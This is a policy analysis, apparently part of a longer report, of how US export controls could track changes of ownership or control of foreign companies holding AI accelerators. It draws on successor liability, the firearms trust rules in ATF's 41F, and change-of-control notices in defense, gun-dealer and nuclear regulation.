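Some argue for relying on successor liability instead of transfer reports because buyers who fear penalties will investigate what they are buying and disclose what they find. Under this approach, BIS needs no new register or staff, and the buyer pays for the investigation. The buyer's engineers can also enter the data hall and read 800 serial numbers, and its lawyers can read the contracts, without the consent from Japan that a US inspector would need.

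The more a buyer needs American goods, the more it fears a penalty. BIS would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the United States, but it can deny that company access to items subject to the EAR. A Japanese or German cloud company that needs new Nvidia chips and spare parts would take that threat seriously. A Beijing group, the kind of buyer BIS would most want to hear about, has less to lose because it already needs a licence for advanced chips.

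Buyers do not always investigate well. Sigma-Aldrich, a large chemical company, failed to notice that a business it had acquired needed export licences, and let the shipments continue for over a year. In an insolvency sale, bidders may have only a few days to examine the records. A lawyer checking for past violations looks for missing licences and false declarations, so 40 stolen modules could escape the review if nobody asks the lawyer to count the accelerators.

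Even a buyer that finds a violation can keep it to itself. Under Part 764, a person who learns of a violation "may notify" BIS, but this is not one of the reporting requirements that a company can be punished for ignoring. A bidder's easiest response is to abandon the deal, which leaves it with no liability and none of the chips involved in the violation. Its confidentiality agreement with the seller may discourage it from telling anyone, and the next bidder may be less careful and miss the violation.

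The most serious weakness is that most acquisitions need not involve any violation. Suppose a Singaporean investment fund with no Chinese links buys the Japanese company. Its lawyers spend two months reviewing the export records and find no violations, so they have nothing to disclose, and BIS does not learn that the company holding 800 accelerators has a new ultimate parent. If the buyer is instead a Beijing group, and the purchase of shares is not a transfer under the EAR, the purchase itself adds no violation for a later owner to find. BIS would therefore learn more about badly run companies than about careful ones, even though the chips can train the same models in either case.

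Part 764 contains one duty that might produce a record of a lawful sale. Anyone who has made a statement to BIS must notify it in writing of a later change in a material fact, because BIS treats such statements as continuing in effect. If a Texas exporter reported under §743.10 that a Malaysian recipient had an American parent, and then learned that a Singaporean investor had bought the recipient, the exporter arguably has to write to BIS again. It could reply that its report described the parent on the day of the transaction and is still true. The duty falls on whoever made the statement, not on the buyer, and whoever made the statement may never hear of the sale.

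### Making buyers check old reports

Successor liability would be more useful alongside a reporting duty than in place of one. Failing to file a report that the EAR require is itself a violation, so a company that buys a server business in Johor has to worry about missing §743.10 reports as well as missing licences. If it buys the shares, the business remains liable for those violations. If it buys the assets and carries on the business under the same name, BIS could argue from *Sigma-Aldrich* that the buyer is liable.

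If Japan were covered by a similar duty, a sensible buyer of the Japanese company would compare its filings with the accelerators in its racks. Suppose the reports showed that the company had received 800 accelerators and transferred none, but the buyer's engineers found only 760. The buyer would ask about the other 40 before paying, since it might otherwise have to explain them to BIS later. Each honest sale would then include a private audit of the register. The audit would work best if the seller had to give the buyer its past reports and those reports listed serial numbers.

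Such audits would happen only when a business was sold, and a buyer working with a smuggler would not do them properly. They would also cover only past reports. A buyer that had checked every old report would still have no duty to tell BIS that it was the new owner, unless the rule required the change of control itself to be reported.

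## Firearms held by trusts and companies

The United States has registered certain weapons since 1934, and trusts and companies can be the registered owners. Long before anyone proposed a register of AI chips, officials therefore had to decide whether a new trustee or shareholder should trigger a report.

The National Firearms Act covers machine guns, silencers, short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, grenade launchers and a few disguised weapons such as cane guns. It treats a silencer as a firearm in its own right. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) keeps a register that links each weapon's serial number to its owner's name and address. A seller must apply to ATF before handing over a weapon, and ATF must refuse if the buyer may not legally have it. Because transfers need approval in advance, the system is closer to an export licence than to the monthly §743.10 report.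 Possessing a weapon registered to someone else is also a crime, so a police officer who finds a silencer can check whether the person holding it is the registered owner.

### Transfers under the Act

The National Firearms Act defines a transfer to include "selling, assigning, pledging, leasing, loaning, giving away, or otherwise disposing of" a firearm (*26 USC 5845*). This definition lists transactions, whereas the test under the EAR is a change in end use or end user.

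If the Act's definition applied to servers, the Japanese company would need approval to pledge its 100 servers to a bank, or to sell them on paper to an investor and rent them back. Neither is normally a transfer under the EAR. A three-year lease to another operator would be a transfer under both. The Act's definition would probably not cover giving a new customer remote access, because an operator that sells computing by the hour keeps its hardware. Renting whole machines to a customer that holds the passwords is harder to classify, because a lawyer could call it a lease.

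Neither definition clearly covers the sale of a company that owns firearms. Every verb in the Act's list describes something an owner does with a firearm. If the shareholders of a security company sell all their shares, the company still has its machine guns and has not sold, lent or pledged any of them. The word "include" leaves the list open, but even "otherwise disposing of" implies that the owner gives up the weapon.

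### How a trust becomes the registered owner

The Act is part of federal tax law, which counts trusts, partnerships and companies as "persons", so ATF can register a weapon to any of them. In a trust, trustees manage property that a settlor has set aside for beneficiaries. The steps below follow ATF's *Machineguns, Destructive Devices and Certain Other Firearms; Background Checks for Responsible Persons* (2016), the rule that gun owners call 41F.

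1. The settlor signs a declaration of trust that names the trustees and beneficiaries and defines the trustees' powers.
2. The seller applies to ATF to transfer a silencer to the trust. The application includes the trust's documents and details of the people who control it.
3. ATF checks those people. If it approves the application, it registers the silencer to the trust.
4. A trustee collects the silencer, and from then on any trustee may possess it on the trust's behalf.
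5. The trust later appoints another trustee under its own terms. The new trustee may also possess the silencer, and nobody has to apply to ATF.

A company follows the same steps with articles of incorporation and officers.

The fifth step depends on the Act treating the trust itself as the owner. In ordinary trust law, the trustees hold legal title and a new trustee acquires it. Under the Act, a man who gives his own silencer to a trust of which he is the sole trustee has made a transfer and needs ATF's approval, even if the silencer stays in his home. If the trust later replaces him with three strangers, it has apparently made no transfer. One commenter on 41F said ATF had long held that selling a company, hiring employees or adding trustees does not transfer the firearms, and ATF did not dispute this in its reply.

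The one limit ATF mentioned is that a trust or company must apply again if its ownership or control changes so much that it legally becomes "a new or different entity". ATF gave no example. A merger that ends a company's existence might qualify, but a sale of all its shares ordinarily would not.

Most people who use trusts seem to have innocent reasons. If a husband registers a silencer in his own name and his wife possesses it while he is away, she may be committing a crime. If both are trustees, either may possess it. A trust can also continue after its creator dies, in which case its firearms need no transfer.

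### The gap that 41F closed

Before 41F, an individual who applied for one of these weapons had to supply fingerprints, a photograph and a certificate signed by a local police chief or similar official, but a trust or company did not. In 2009 a trade group, the National Firearms Act Trade and Collectors Association, petitioned ATF to change this. It was concerned that people legally barred from having firearms, such as convicted felons, could get them through a trust without a background check.

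ATF received about 840 applications involving trusts and other legal entities without a firearms licence in 2000, 12,600 in 2009 and 40,700 in 2012. In 2014 it processed 115,829 applications from such entities, almost three quarters of the total of 159,646. The 2014 figure is for applications processed, not received, so it isn't exactly comparable with the earlier ones, but the growth is clear. ATF counted applications, not owners, so a trust that bought ten silencers could appear ten times. When a commenter objected to this, ATF replied that what mattered was how many transfers had taken place without a check.

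ATF had less evidence that felons were using trusts. It described one application that it refused only because an employee noticed that the trust's name and the firearm matched an individual's application that ATF had recently denied. If the name or the firearm had been different, ATF might have approved it.

Between 2010 and 2014, ATF rejected about 270 of 115,842 applications by individuals, or 0.23 per cent, because of background checks. At the same rate, it would have rejected about 500 of the 217,996 applications that trusts and entities filed in those years. ATF preferred the FBI's denial rate for gun buyers in general, 1.24 per cent, which would give about 2,700. The lower rate seems the better starting point because it concerns the same kinds of weapons. But anyone who expected to fail a check had a good reason to apply through a trust, so checks on those applications could have led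 to well over 500 rejections.

### Responsible persons

ATF published rule 41F on 15 January 2016, and it took effect on 13 July. The rule gives trusts and companies duties similar to those of individuals by defining a "responsible person" as any individual who can decide, directly or through others, how the trust or company receives, possesses, moves or disposes of its firearms. ATF's examples include settlors, trustees, partners, directors, officers and owners. A beneficiary without such powers may be left out.

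When a trust or company applies for a weapon, each responsible person must complete a form giving their name, position, home address and date of birth, and must supply a recent photograph and two sets of fingerprints. According to ATF's questions and answers on the rule, each must also notify a chief law enforcement officer, such as a police chief or sheriff, in their own area. The trust or company must attach its founding documents. If ATF has approved another application from it within the past 24 months and the documents haven't changed, it may certify this instead of sending them again.

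From a sample of 454 applications, ATF estimated that trusts and companies had an average of two responsible persons each. It estimated that each application would cost applicants about $219, including the cost of notifying police.

### Objections to the checks

ATF received more than 9,500 comments on its draft, most of them hostile. Many commenters pointed out that anyone collecting a weapon from a licensed dealer for a trust already had to pass a background check. ATF answered that the check covered only the person who collected the weapon. If one trustee was a felon, the trust could send another trustee to collect a silencer, and the felon could then take it home.

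Others asked what crimes the rule would prevent. ATF had found 12 incidents between 2006 and 2014 in which owners of registered weapons had been convicted of crimes, but it had no evidence that they had used those weapons. It argued that Congress had told it to keep the weapons from certain people regardless of their intentions, and that the low crime figures might reflect the success of the register. The first argument is legally sound, but the second could defend almost any register, since crime might be low whether or not the register was useful.

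ATF's draft rule had listed beneficiaries and shareholders among possible responsible persons. Commenters asked whether ATF meant to fingerprint toddlers, and a dealer gave the example of a company with over 4,000 employees in 38 states. ATF removed beneficiaries from its list of examples and explained that shareholders count only if they can direct what the company does with its firearms. But it refused to let a trust name one person as the responsible person for the whole trust, because several people may be able to direct what the trust does with its firearms.

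Some owners said their trust deeds already removed any trustee who lost the right to have firearms. ATF replied that it could not enforce private agreements and that a trust might have no way to run a background check on its own trustees. The same reply would apply to a data center company that offered its shareholders' agreement as proof that no restricted buyer could take it over.

### People who join after approval

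In the 2013 draft, ATF said it was considering whether to make new responsible persons send in the form within 30 days of a change. The final rule does not require this. A trust or company has to identify its current responsible persons only when it next applies for a weapon, or if it has become a new entity.

Commenters argued that the Act lets ATF identify the recipient at the time of a transfer but gives it no power over the recipient afterwards. They also said that companies change managers constantly and sometimes temporarily, that small ones have nobody to handle the paperwork, and that it may be unclear who is in charge. Several feared that a police chief could block the sale of a company or the appointment of a trustee by refusing to sign a certificate.

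ATF gave little explanation for its decision. It noted that it had asked for views on the 30-day form but had not formally proposed it. The concern about a police veto no longer applied by then, because ATF had replaced the certificate with a notice. The argument about legal power is harder to dismiss, because the Act requires an application for a transfer, and adding a trustee is not a transfer. Congress could avoid this problem in a law on AI chips by covering later changes of control from the start. Licensed gun dealers already have to report such changes.

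### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 Congress cut the transfer tax on silencers and short-barrelled guns from $200 to zero, starting in January 2026, and kept the $200 tax on machine guns and grenade launchers. Owners still have to register all of these weapons and get approval for transfers. Gun groups have sued, arguing that the register depended on Congress's power to tax and is invalid without the tax.

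In May 2026 ATF proposed, in a Federal Register notice, to end the requirement to send copies of applications and responsible persons' forms to local police. *ATF Announces Historic Firearms Regulatory Reform Package Emphasizing Modernization and Burden Reduction*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that ATF cited long-standing legal challenges and a limited effect on public safety.

ATF's *Joint Registration for Spouses Under the National Firearms Act* (2026) would let a married couple register a weapon together, so that both could possess it without forming a trust. If couples did this, the register would be more informative, because it would name both people who may hold the weapon instead of just a trust. As ATF summarises them, neither proposal would require a trust to report a new trustee.

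### A silencer, then 100 servers

Suppose Anna and Ben are the trustees of the Oak Trust, which applies for a silencer. Anna, who also created the trust, later gives up all her powers over it.

| Month | Event | Register entry for the silencer | Who may hold it | Has ATF checked them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ATF approves the transfer | Oak Trust, its address, the serial number | Anna and Ben | Both |
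| 8 | Carl replaces Anna | Unchanged | Ben and Carl | Only Ben |
| 20 | Dora replaces Ben | Unchanged | Carl and Dora | Neither |
| 23 | The trust applies for a second silencer | Unchanged | Carl and Dora | ATF checks both before it decides |

In month 23, the trust is still within 24 months of its first approval, but it can't use the short certification because its trustees have changed. It has to send forms and fingerprints for Carl and Dora. If Carl is a felon, ATF will discover this and refuse to approve the second silencer, 15 months after he gained access to the first. His possession was illegal all that time, but the register didn't show it. If the trust never applies for another weapon, ATF may never learn about Carl and Dora.

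Suppose Japan kept a similar register of AI chips. In month 0, the register lists the Japanese company as the owner of 800 accelerators in 100 servers, and officials check the two founders, who each own half the shares. A Beijing group buys one founder's half in month 8 and the other's in month 20. After both sales, the company name, Osaka address and 800 serial numbers in the entry are all still correct.

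If the company ordered another 20 servers in month 23, it would have to identify the Beijing group. But a group that bought the company for its 800 H100s might not order anything for years. If a register checks owners only at the next purchase, a new parent can put off buying until after it has trained its model.

### How far the comparison holds

The two cases differ most obviously in scale. Under ATF's usual practice of one application per weapon, the Japanese company would need 800 approvals. At $219 each, these would cost about $175,000, or 0.6 per cent of the servers' assumed price of $30 million. The delay would be worse, because accelerators lose value every month and ATF expected 41F to lengthen processing from four months to between six and eight. xAI's first data center in Memphis, with about 200,000 GPUs, would have needed more approvals than ATF processed for the whole country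 in 2014. A chip register would have to accept one filing for a large batch, probably after the transfer. ATF already accepts some group filings, such as a single form for 20 to 40 weapons going to a police department.

Someone must hold a silencer to use it, so a rule about possession covers nearly everyone who could use one. But a customer in Munich can use all 800 accelerators in Osaka remotely. The definition of a responsible person is based on possession, because all the powers it lists concern receiving, keeping, moving or disposing of a weapon. A manager who chose the Japanese company's customers but could not ship or sell a server would fall outside it. A version for chips would have to add the power to decide who uses them.

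It would also have to name companies. A responsible person under 41F is always an individual, which suits a rule meant to find felons. BIS cares about where an ultimate parent has its headquarters, and it could not learn that from the names and fingerprints of the Japanese company's directors.

A chip rule also cannot separate benefit from control as neatly as a gun rule can. American courts have let felons keep an ownership interest in firearms through a trust, provided that the felons cannot possess or control the guns. A felon who receives only the proceeds of a sale is no danger with that gun. But if the Beijing group gave up its votes in the Japanese company and kept a contractual right to half the company's computing power, it would still have what it wanted from the chips.

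Self-incrimination law would restrict a chip register less than it has restricted the firearms register. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that a man charged with possessing an unregistered weapon could rely on his right not to incriminate himself, because registering it would have helped prosecutors convict him. Congress then barred the government from using registration details against an owner for past or current offences, except to prosecute false statements. Companies have no such right in American law, so a chip register could require a company to list all its chips, including any it should not have, though a smuggler would be unlikely to provide a full list.

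Under 41F, an executor may hold a dead person's firearms while settling the estate without this counting as a transfer, but must apply to transfer them before probate closes. Commenters asked ATF to extend the provision to bankruptcies and company dissolutions, and it declined to do so in that rule. With a small change, the provision would suit chips well. A lender that repossessed 100 servers could have a similar grace period while it looked for a buyer. Servers would need a fixed limit of perhaps 90 days, because storage in a warehouse has no set end point like the close of probate. The exemption should also end as soon as anyone switches the servers on.

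The commenters' complaint about paperwork applies much less to chips. ATF would have had to process notices from families and small businesses, often about a single silencer. A data center company with 800 accelerators has directors, lawyers and a list of its shareholders, and one notice would update the record for all of them.

Under a test like ATF's, daily share trading would not require constant reports. If the Japanese company were listed on the Tokyo exchange, thousands of its shares might change hands every day, but a pension fund that bought 1 per cent of the shares could not direct what happened to the servers, so it would not count. The company might go years without anything to report. The difficult case is an investor that buys a little every week until it can choose the board. No single trade clearly gives it control, and the company may not know who is behind the purchases.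 A rule for listed companies would therefore need to set a fixed percentage at which control is presumed, and to put part of the duty to report on the investor, who knows what it has bought.

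## Reporting changes of control: precedents, arguments and objections

A rule on AI chips based on sales, shipments or end users can miss the sale of the company that owns the chips. One remedy is a change-of-control notice, a duty to tell an authority when a company holding a licence or a controlled item has new owners or controllers.

1. A transfer report exists to show who can direct the computing that the chips provide.
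2. That power can pass to someone new without a change in legal ownership of the chips, and without the chips moving.
3. The authority would not reliably learn of the change in another way at a reasonable cost.
4. Therefore, someone should have to report a change of control.

### If the chips have not moved

Supporters of location checks can reject the first premise by arguing that the aim is to keep chips out of China, and a chip that responds from Osaka is not in China, whoever owns it. A location check does not depend on the owner's honesty or require information about shareholders. The chips also remain under Japanese law, so if the Japanese government found that a hostile group had bought the company, it could try to stop the machines.

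A trained model can leave Japan even if the chips cannot, which weakens this view. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send it to Beijing in under three minutes. By the time the Japanese authorities had a reason to act, the group might already have the model it wanted.

The November rule shows that BIS no longer relies on location alone. Still, the first premise reflects a choice about what the policy is for, and a government could choose differently. A government that only wanted to find smuggled chips should spend its money on location checks, and a change-of-control notice would add little.

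### When control passes

One objection to the second premise is that buying shares does not in itself give the buyer access to the computers. A Beijing group that buys the Japanese company gains the right to appoint directors, but they may keep the same managers, customers and programs. If a Chinese customer later rents enough of the computing power, the Remote Access Rule already requires a licence.

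But a notice is most useful before anything changes in the data hall. BIS could use it to warn suppliers or ask the Japanese government to examine the purchase. The group could also have the Japanese company train models on its own account instead of becoming a customer, and it is unclear whether §744.24 covers a company that uses its own machines.

A related objection is that "control" is too vague for a legal duty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses radioactive materials in the United States, has nevertheless worked with a short definition. Its 2016 guidance treats control as the authority to decide when and how a licence will be used. The NRC decides case by case whether a sale of stock transfers that authority. To help it decide, the licensee supplies charts of the corporate structure before and after the deal.

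This works for an agency that already has a file on every licensee. A data center company needs a firmer test, because it has to judge for itself whether it must report and faces a penalty if it is wrong.

### What each trigger would record

The table applies four possible triggers to the four events in the running example. The last column tracks the ultimate parent of whichever company owns the chips.

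| Event | Title | Location | End user | Ultimate parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company sells the 100 servers to another operator | The buyer as the new owner | A move, if the buyer's hall is far enough away | The buyer as the new operator | The buyer's parent, unless both companies have the same one |
| It leases the servers for three years to a firm that installs them in its own building | Nothing | A move, if the building is far enough away | The lessee | Nothing |
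| It rents out the computing over the internet | Nothing | Nothing | The customer, but only if a remote user counts as an end user | Nothing |
| Its shareholders sell the company to a foreign group | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, on the plain wording of the EAR | The foreign group |

A title trigger records only the sale of the servers. Only the ultimate-parent trigger records the sale of the company, but it misses the lease and the rental. A rule that used both the end user and the ultimate parent would record all four events, as long as it counted large remote customers as end users. Location checks would not record any more events, but they could expose a false report, such as one that placed the servers in Osaka when they had gone abroad.

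The ultimate-parent trigger would also produce some reports of little interest. Suppose the Japanese company's two founders put a new holding company above it to reduce their taxes. The ultimate parent would change, but the same two people would still make the decisions. Nuclear law covers such changes anyway. In a 1998 rule reproduced by vLex, the NRC gave the creation of a holding company over an existing licensee as an example of an indirect transfer. For chips, a one-page notice that the founders still control the company should be enough.

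### Customer checks and other sources of the same facts

Cloud companies could object to the third premise by arguing that checks on customers would work better. Customers run the programs, operators already have contracts with them, and the November rule already makes suppliers ask how operators screen their customers. Customers also change much more often than parent companies do. If the concern is that a Chinese developer might rent the 800 accelerators, a customer check addresses it directly, while a notice about the operator's shareholders does not.

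This argument is right for rentals, but customer checks depend on the operator's good faith, and a sale can replace the people who run them. After a Beijing group bought the Japanese company, the group's appointees would screen the customers. With an ownership notice, BIS would know when to stop trusting an operator's checks.

Another government may also already know about the sale. Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires foreign investors to notify the Japanese government before they buy shares in companies in sensitive sectors, which probably include data center operators. If so, the Japanese government would learn of the Beijing group's plan before the US government did. The filing might not list the 800 accelerators, BIS would not automatically see it, and a purchase by another Japanese group would not require one. But for foreign purchases in Japan, an agreement to share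 these filings might provide much of the same information as a new report and cause less resentment.

### Defense exporters, gun dealers and nuclear licensees

US agencies already require change-of-control notices in several fields.

| Regime | What sets off the duty | Deadline | Who files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense exporters, 22 CFR 122.4(a) | A change in ownership or control, among other changes | Within 5 days after the event | The registered company |
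| Defense exporters, 22 CFR 122.4(b) | A planned sale of ownership or control to a foreign person | At least 60 days before the sale | The registered company |
| Gun dealers, 27 CFR 478.54 | A direct or indirect change in actual or legal control | Within 30 days after the change | The licensed company |
| Nuclear materials licences, 10 CFR 30.34(b) | A direct or indirect transfer of control of the licence | Before the transfer, which needs written consent | The existing licensee, with information from the buyer |

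Companies that make or export military goods must register with the State Department. Under §122.4 (FindLaw, 2025), they must notify the department within five days of a change in owners, directors or senior officers, and a senior officer, such as the chief executive, must sign the notice. They must also give 60 days' notice before a sale to a foreign buyer. This rule does not require the department's permission for the sale, but it gives the department time to decide whether to use its powers over the licences involved. After a merger, the new company must list the export licences it intends to keep using. Any licence it leaves out "will be considered invalid", which gives the company a strong commercial reason to file.

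In a May 2024 Federal Register notice, the State Department estimated that 698 companies and individuals a year would submit the form used to report these changes, and that each would need two hours. Arms brokers also use the form. The estimate suggests that the form is in regular use, but it does not show how many companies fail to file it.

**Gun dealers.** The dealers' rule has the most useful wording for the sale of a company. ATF's *Change of control* covers a change in stock ownership "in the licensed corporation or in any other corporation", so it applies when someone buys the dealer's parent. The dealer must report the change under penalty of perjury and can keep trading, but it must file a new application when its licence expires. If a different company takes over the business, it needs its own licence before it acquires the guns, according to Small Arms Review. ATF therefore requires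 only a notice for the equivalent of a share sale, but approval for the equivalent of an asset sale.

Evidence on compliance is limited. The Trace's *27 CFR 478.54*, part of a database of ATF inspection reports, lists 12 reports that cite a failure to give this notice, or 0.6 per cent of the total. Ten of the inspections ended in a warning letter, and two led to revocation or a refusal to renew the licence. All 12 businesses had at least one other violation, and one had 19 in all, so the missing notice may not have decided the outcome. The low rate could mean that most dealers comply, or equally that inspectors, who spend their time comparing guns with sales records, seldom ask who owns the shares.

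**Nuclear materials.** The strictest of the three regimes forbids the transfer until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) consents. In *Regulatory Requirements for Transfer of Control (Change of Ownership)* (2016), the NRC asks most licensees to apply at least 90 days ahead, or six months ahead in harder cases, which may include those with foreign owners. The commission posts each application on its website, takes public comments for 30 days and allows 60 days for hearing requests. It typically treats a transfer without proper notification as a Severity Level III violation, the third of four levels, and may fine either party.

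Some licensees have still overlooked the duty. The NRC first reminded licensees about unauthorized transfers in March 1989 and has issued further guidance since. A data center company that has never dealt with BIS is likely to need reminding more than companies licensed to handle radioactive material.

Advance approval would be a poor model for most chip owners. A sale between two Japanese groups raises little concern, and a wait of 90 days or more could make it fall through. The two-part rule for defense exporters fits better. Chip owners would send BIS a brief notice after an ordinary sale, but would have to give notice 60 days before a sale to a restricted-country buyer. BIS could not block the sale of a Japanese company, but it could use those 60 days to write to Nvidia and the server makers, and to ask Japan to use its own powers over foreign investment.

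### Reaching a company in Osaka

All three regimes apply to companies that already had to register with a US agency or get a licence from one. The Japanese company has done neither. Convergence Analysis found no precedent for compulsory reporting of transfers between two foreign companies, and these three regimes do not provide one.

The legal basis for a reporting duty is also uncertain. The 2018 statute lets BIS regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and a sale of shares is arguably none of these. A free-standing duty to report such sales would therefore invite a legal challenge.

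BIS would have a stronger basis for the duty if it attached it to the shipment of the chips. It could add a sentence to suppliers' existing written warning about later changes of use, saying that the recipient must also report any change of ultimate parent. In the five countries with a licence requirement, BIS could make a promise to report such changes a condition of the exclusion for American-owned companies.

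That would cover only chips shipped after the change. For the 800 accelerators already in Osaka, BIS could ask the company to report its current parent before it receives new chips or replacement modules. The company would have a reason to agree as long as it needed Nvidia's products.

### Lawful firms and violators

Industry can also object that honest companies would fill in the forms while smugglers filed nothing. Honest companies would bear a burden, but it is easy to exaggerate. By the State Department's figures, the 698 notices take a total of 1,396 hours a year, less than one full-time employee works. That total may understate the time an investment fund needs to trace its owners through several countries, and it excludes the work of the officials who read the notices. Even so, a company being sold already has lawyers who know the required information.

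The second half of the objection is more serious. A front company owned on paper by a Singapore resident but directed from Shenzhen will not disclose that arrangement in a notice, and truthful entries from other companies could make officials too confident in the register.

A duty to report still gives investigators a violation that is easier to prove than smuggling. To show that a company failed to report a new parent company, they need the date of the share sale and the absence of a notice. They don't have to establish where the chips went or what they computed. The seller, lenders and lawyers are also witnesses to the sale, and few of them would want to share a penalty with the buyer.

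The size of the penalty matters. The buyer of $30 million worth of servers would not worry about a warning letter, the usual result in the gun dealers' cases, but might worry about losing access to new chips.

The objection also depends on the notice being mainly for catching violators. An authority that wants to know who can train a powerful model needs the honest filings.

### How much ownership, and how many chips

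BIS chose a simple ownership threshold of 50 per cent for the Affiliates Rule. The threshold may not be final, since Dechert report that BIS extended the rule's suspension without considering the public comments on it. The threshold also does not cover a buyer that gains control with a smaller stake.

The defense trade regulations deal with this through a second test, which presumes foreign control once foreigners hold 25 per cent of the voting shares, unless one American holds at least as much. An adapted version might presume that a Beijing group with 30 per cent of the Japanese company controls it if the other shares are widely scattered, but not if a founder holds 40 per cent. Either side could rebut the presumption with evidence about who appoints the directors and chooses the customers. Starting from a fixed percentage would give companies more certainty than the NRC's case-by-case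 test.

A minimum fleet size would exempt small laboratories from reporting. BIS could use the 12 million TPP in §744.24, which the Japanese company exceeds with 800 H100s. But if the minimum applied only to the fleet of the company being sold, a buyer could acquire ten companies with 400 H100s each, for a total of 4,000 accelerators and about 63 million TPP, without reporting any of the purchases. The test should therefore add the acquired company's chips to those the buyer already controls. The buyer would then have to report from the second purchase onward, because two such companies have about 12.7 million TPP between them.

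For leases and long rentals, the rule also needs a minimum length. Ninety days would exclude most short jobs. In that time, at 40 per cent of their maximum 16-bit speed, 800 H100s could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and about 32,500 could perform 10²⁶, the amount at which BIS's 2024 proposal would have required notice of a training run. A flat 90-day minimum would therefore let a customer with the larger fleet finish such a run unreported. A limit based on capacity multiplied by time would be better, because larger fleets would become reportable sooner. The rule should also count renewals, or a customer could avoid reporting by signing a new one-month contract every month.

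### Who files, and how early

In all three precedents, the duty falls on the company that holds the registration or licence. After a share sale, that company still exists, knows how many chips it has and can sign a notice. But the buyer now controls it, and a buyer with something to hide can tell it not to report the sale. Making the buyer jointly responsible would help, partly because the buyer knows its own ultimate parent better than the acquired company does.

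The 60-day advance notice creates a confidentiality problem. If news of a sale leaks, customers may leave, rival bidders may appear and a listed company's share price may move. The NRC publishes transfer applications, but licensees can ask it to withhold sensitive information. A chip rule could instead keep notices secret until the sale closed.

The 60 days are counted back from the closing of the sale, which often comes months after the parties sign, so the problem is smaller than it first appears. A listed company will usually have announced the deal by the time the 60 days begin. Insolvencies are more difficult, because a trustee may need to sell within weeks. NRC licensees must notify the commission immediately after a bankruptcy petition involving them or a company that controls them. If large chip owners had to give similar notice, BIS could start checking likely bidders before the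 trustee chose one.

A Japanese company may also object to telling the US government about a sale before it tells its own customers. This objection would be much weaker if Japan collected the notices and passed on only those involving restricted-country buyers, but BIS would then depend on Japan's judgement about which notices mattered.

### Periodic statements

Instead of reporting each event, every large owner could file a yearly statement of its accelerators, their sites, its ultimate parent and its main lessees. The owner would name whoever was in control on the filing date, so nobody would have to decide when a gradual purchase of shares had become a change of control. Each statement would also correct earlier mistakes and account for chips that the owner had scrapped or replaced.

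The disadvantage is delay. If the statement described ownership on 31 December, a Beijing group could buy the Japanese company in January, use all 800 accelerators for 11 months and sell the company in early December. Neither statement would show a foreign owner, although the group could have performed about 9 × 10²⁴ operations in between.

The defense trade rules combine prompt notices with annual reporting. Registrants must report a new owner within five days, but can leave less important changes until they renew their registration each year. Rules for chips could similarly require prompt notice of a new ultimate parent or a long lease of a large fleet, and leave replaced modules, short leases and small moves for the yearly statement. In most years, the Japanese company would then file only that statement.
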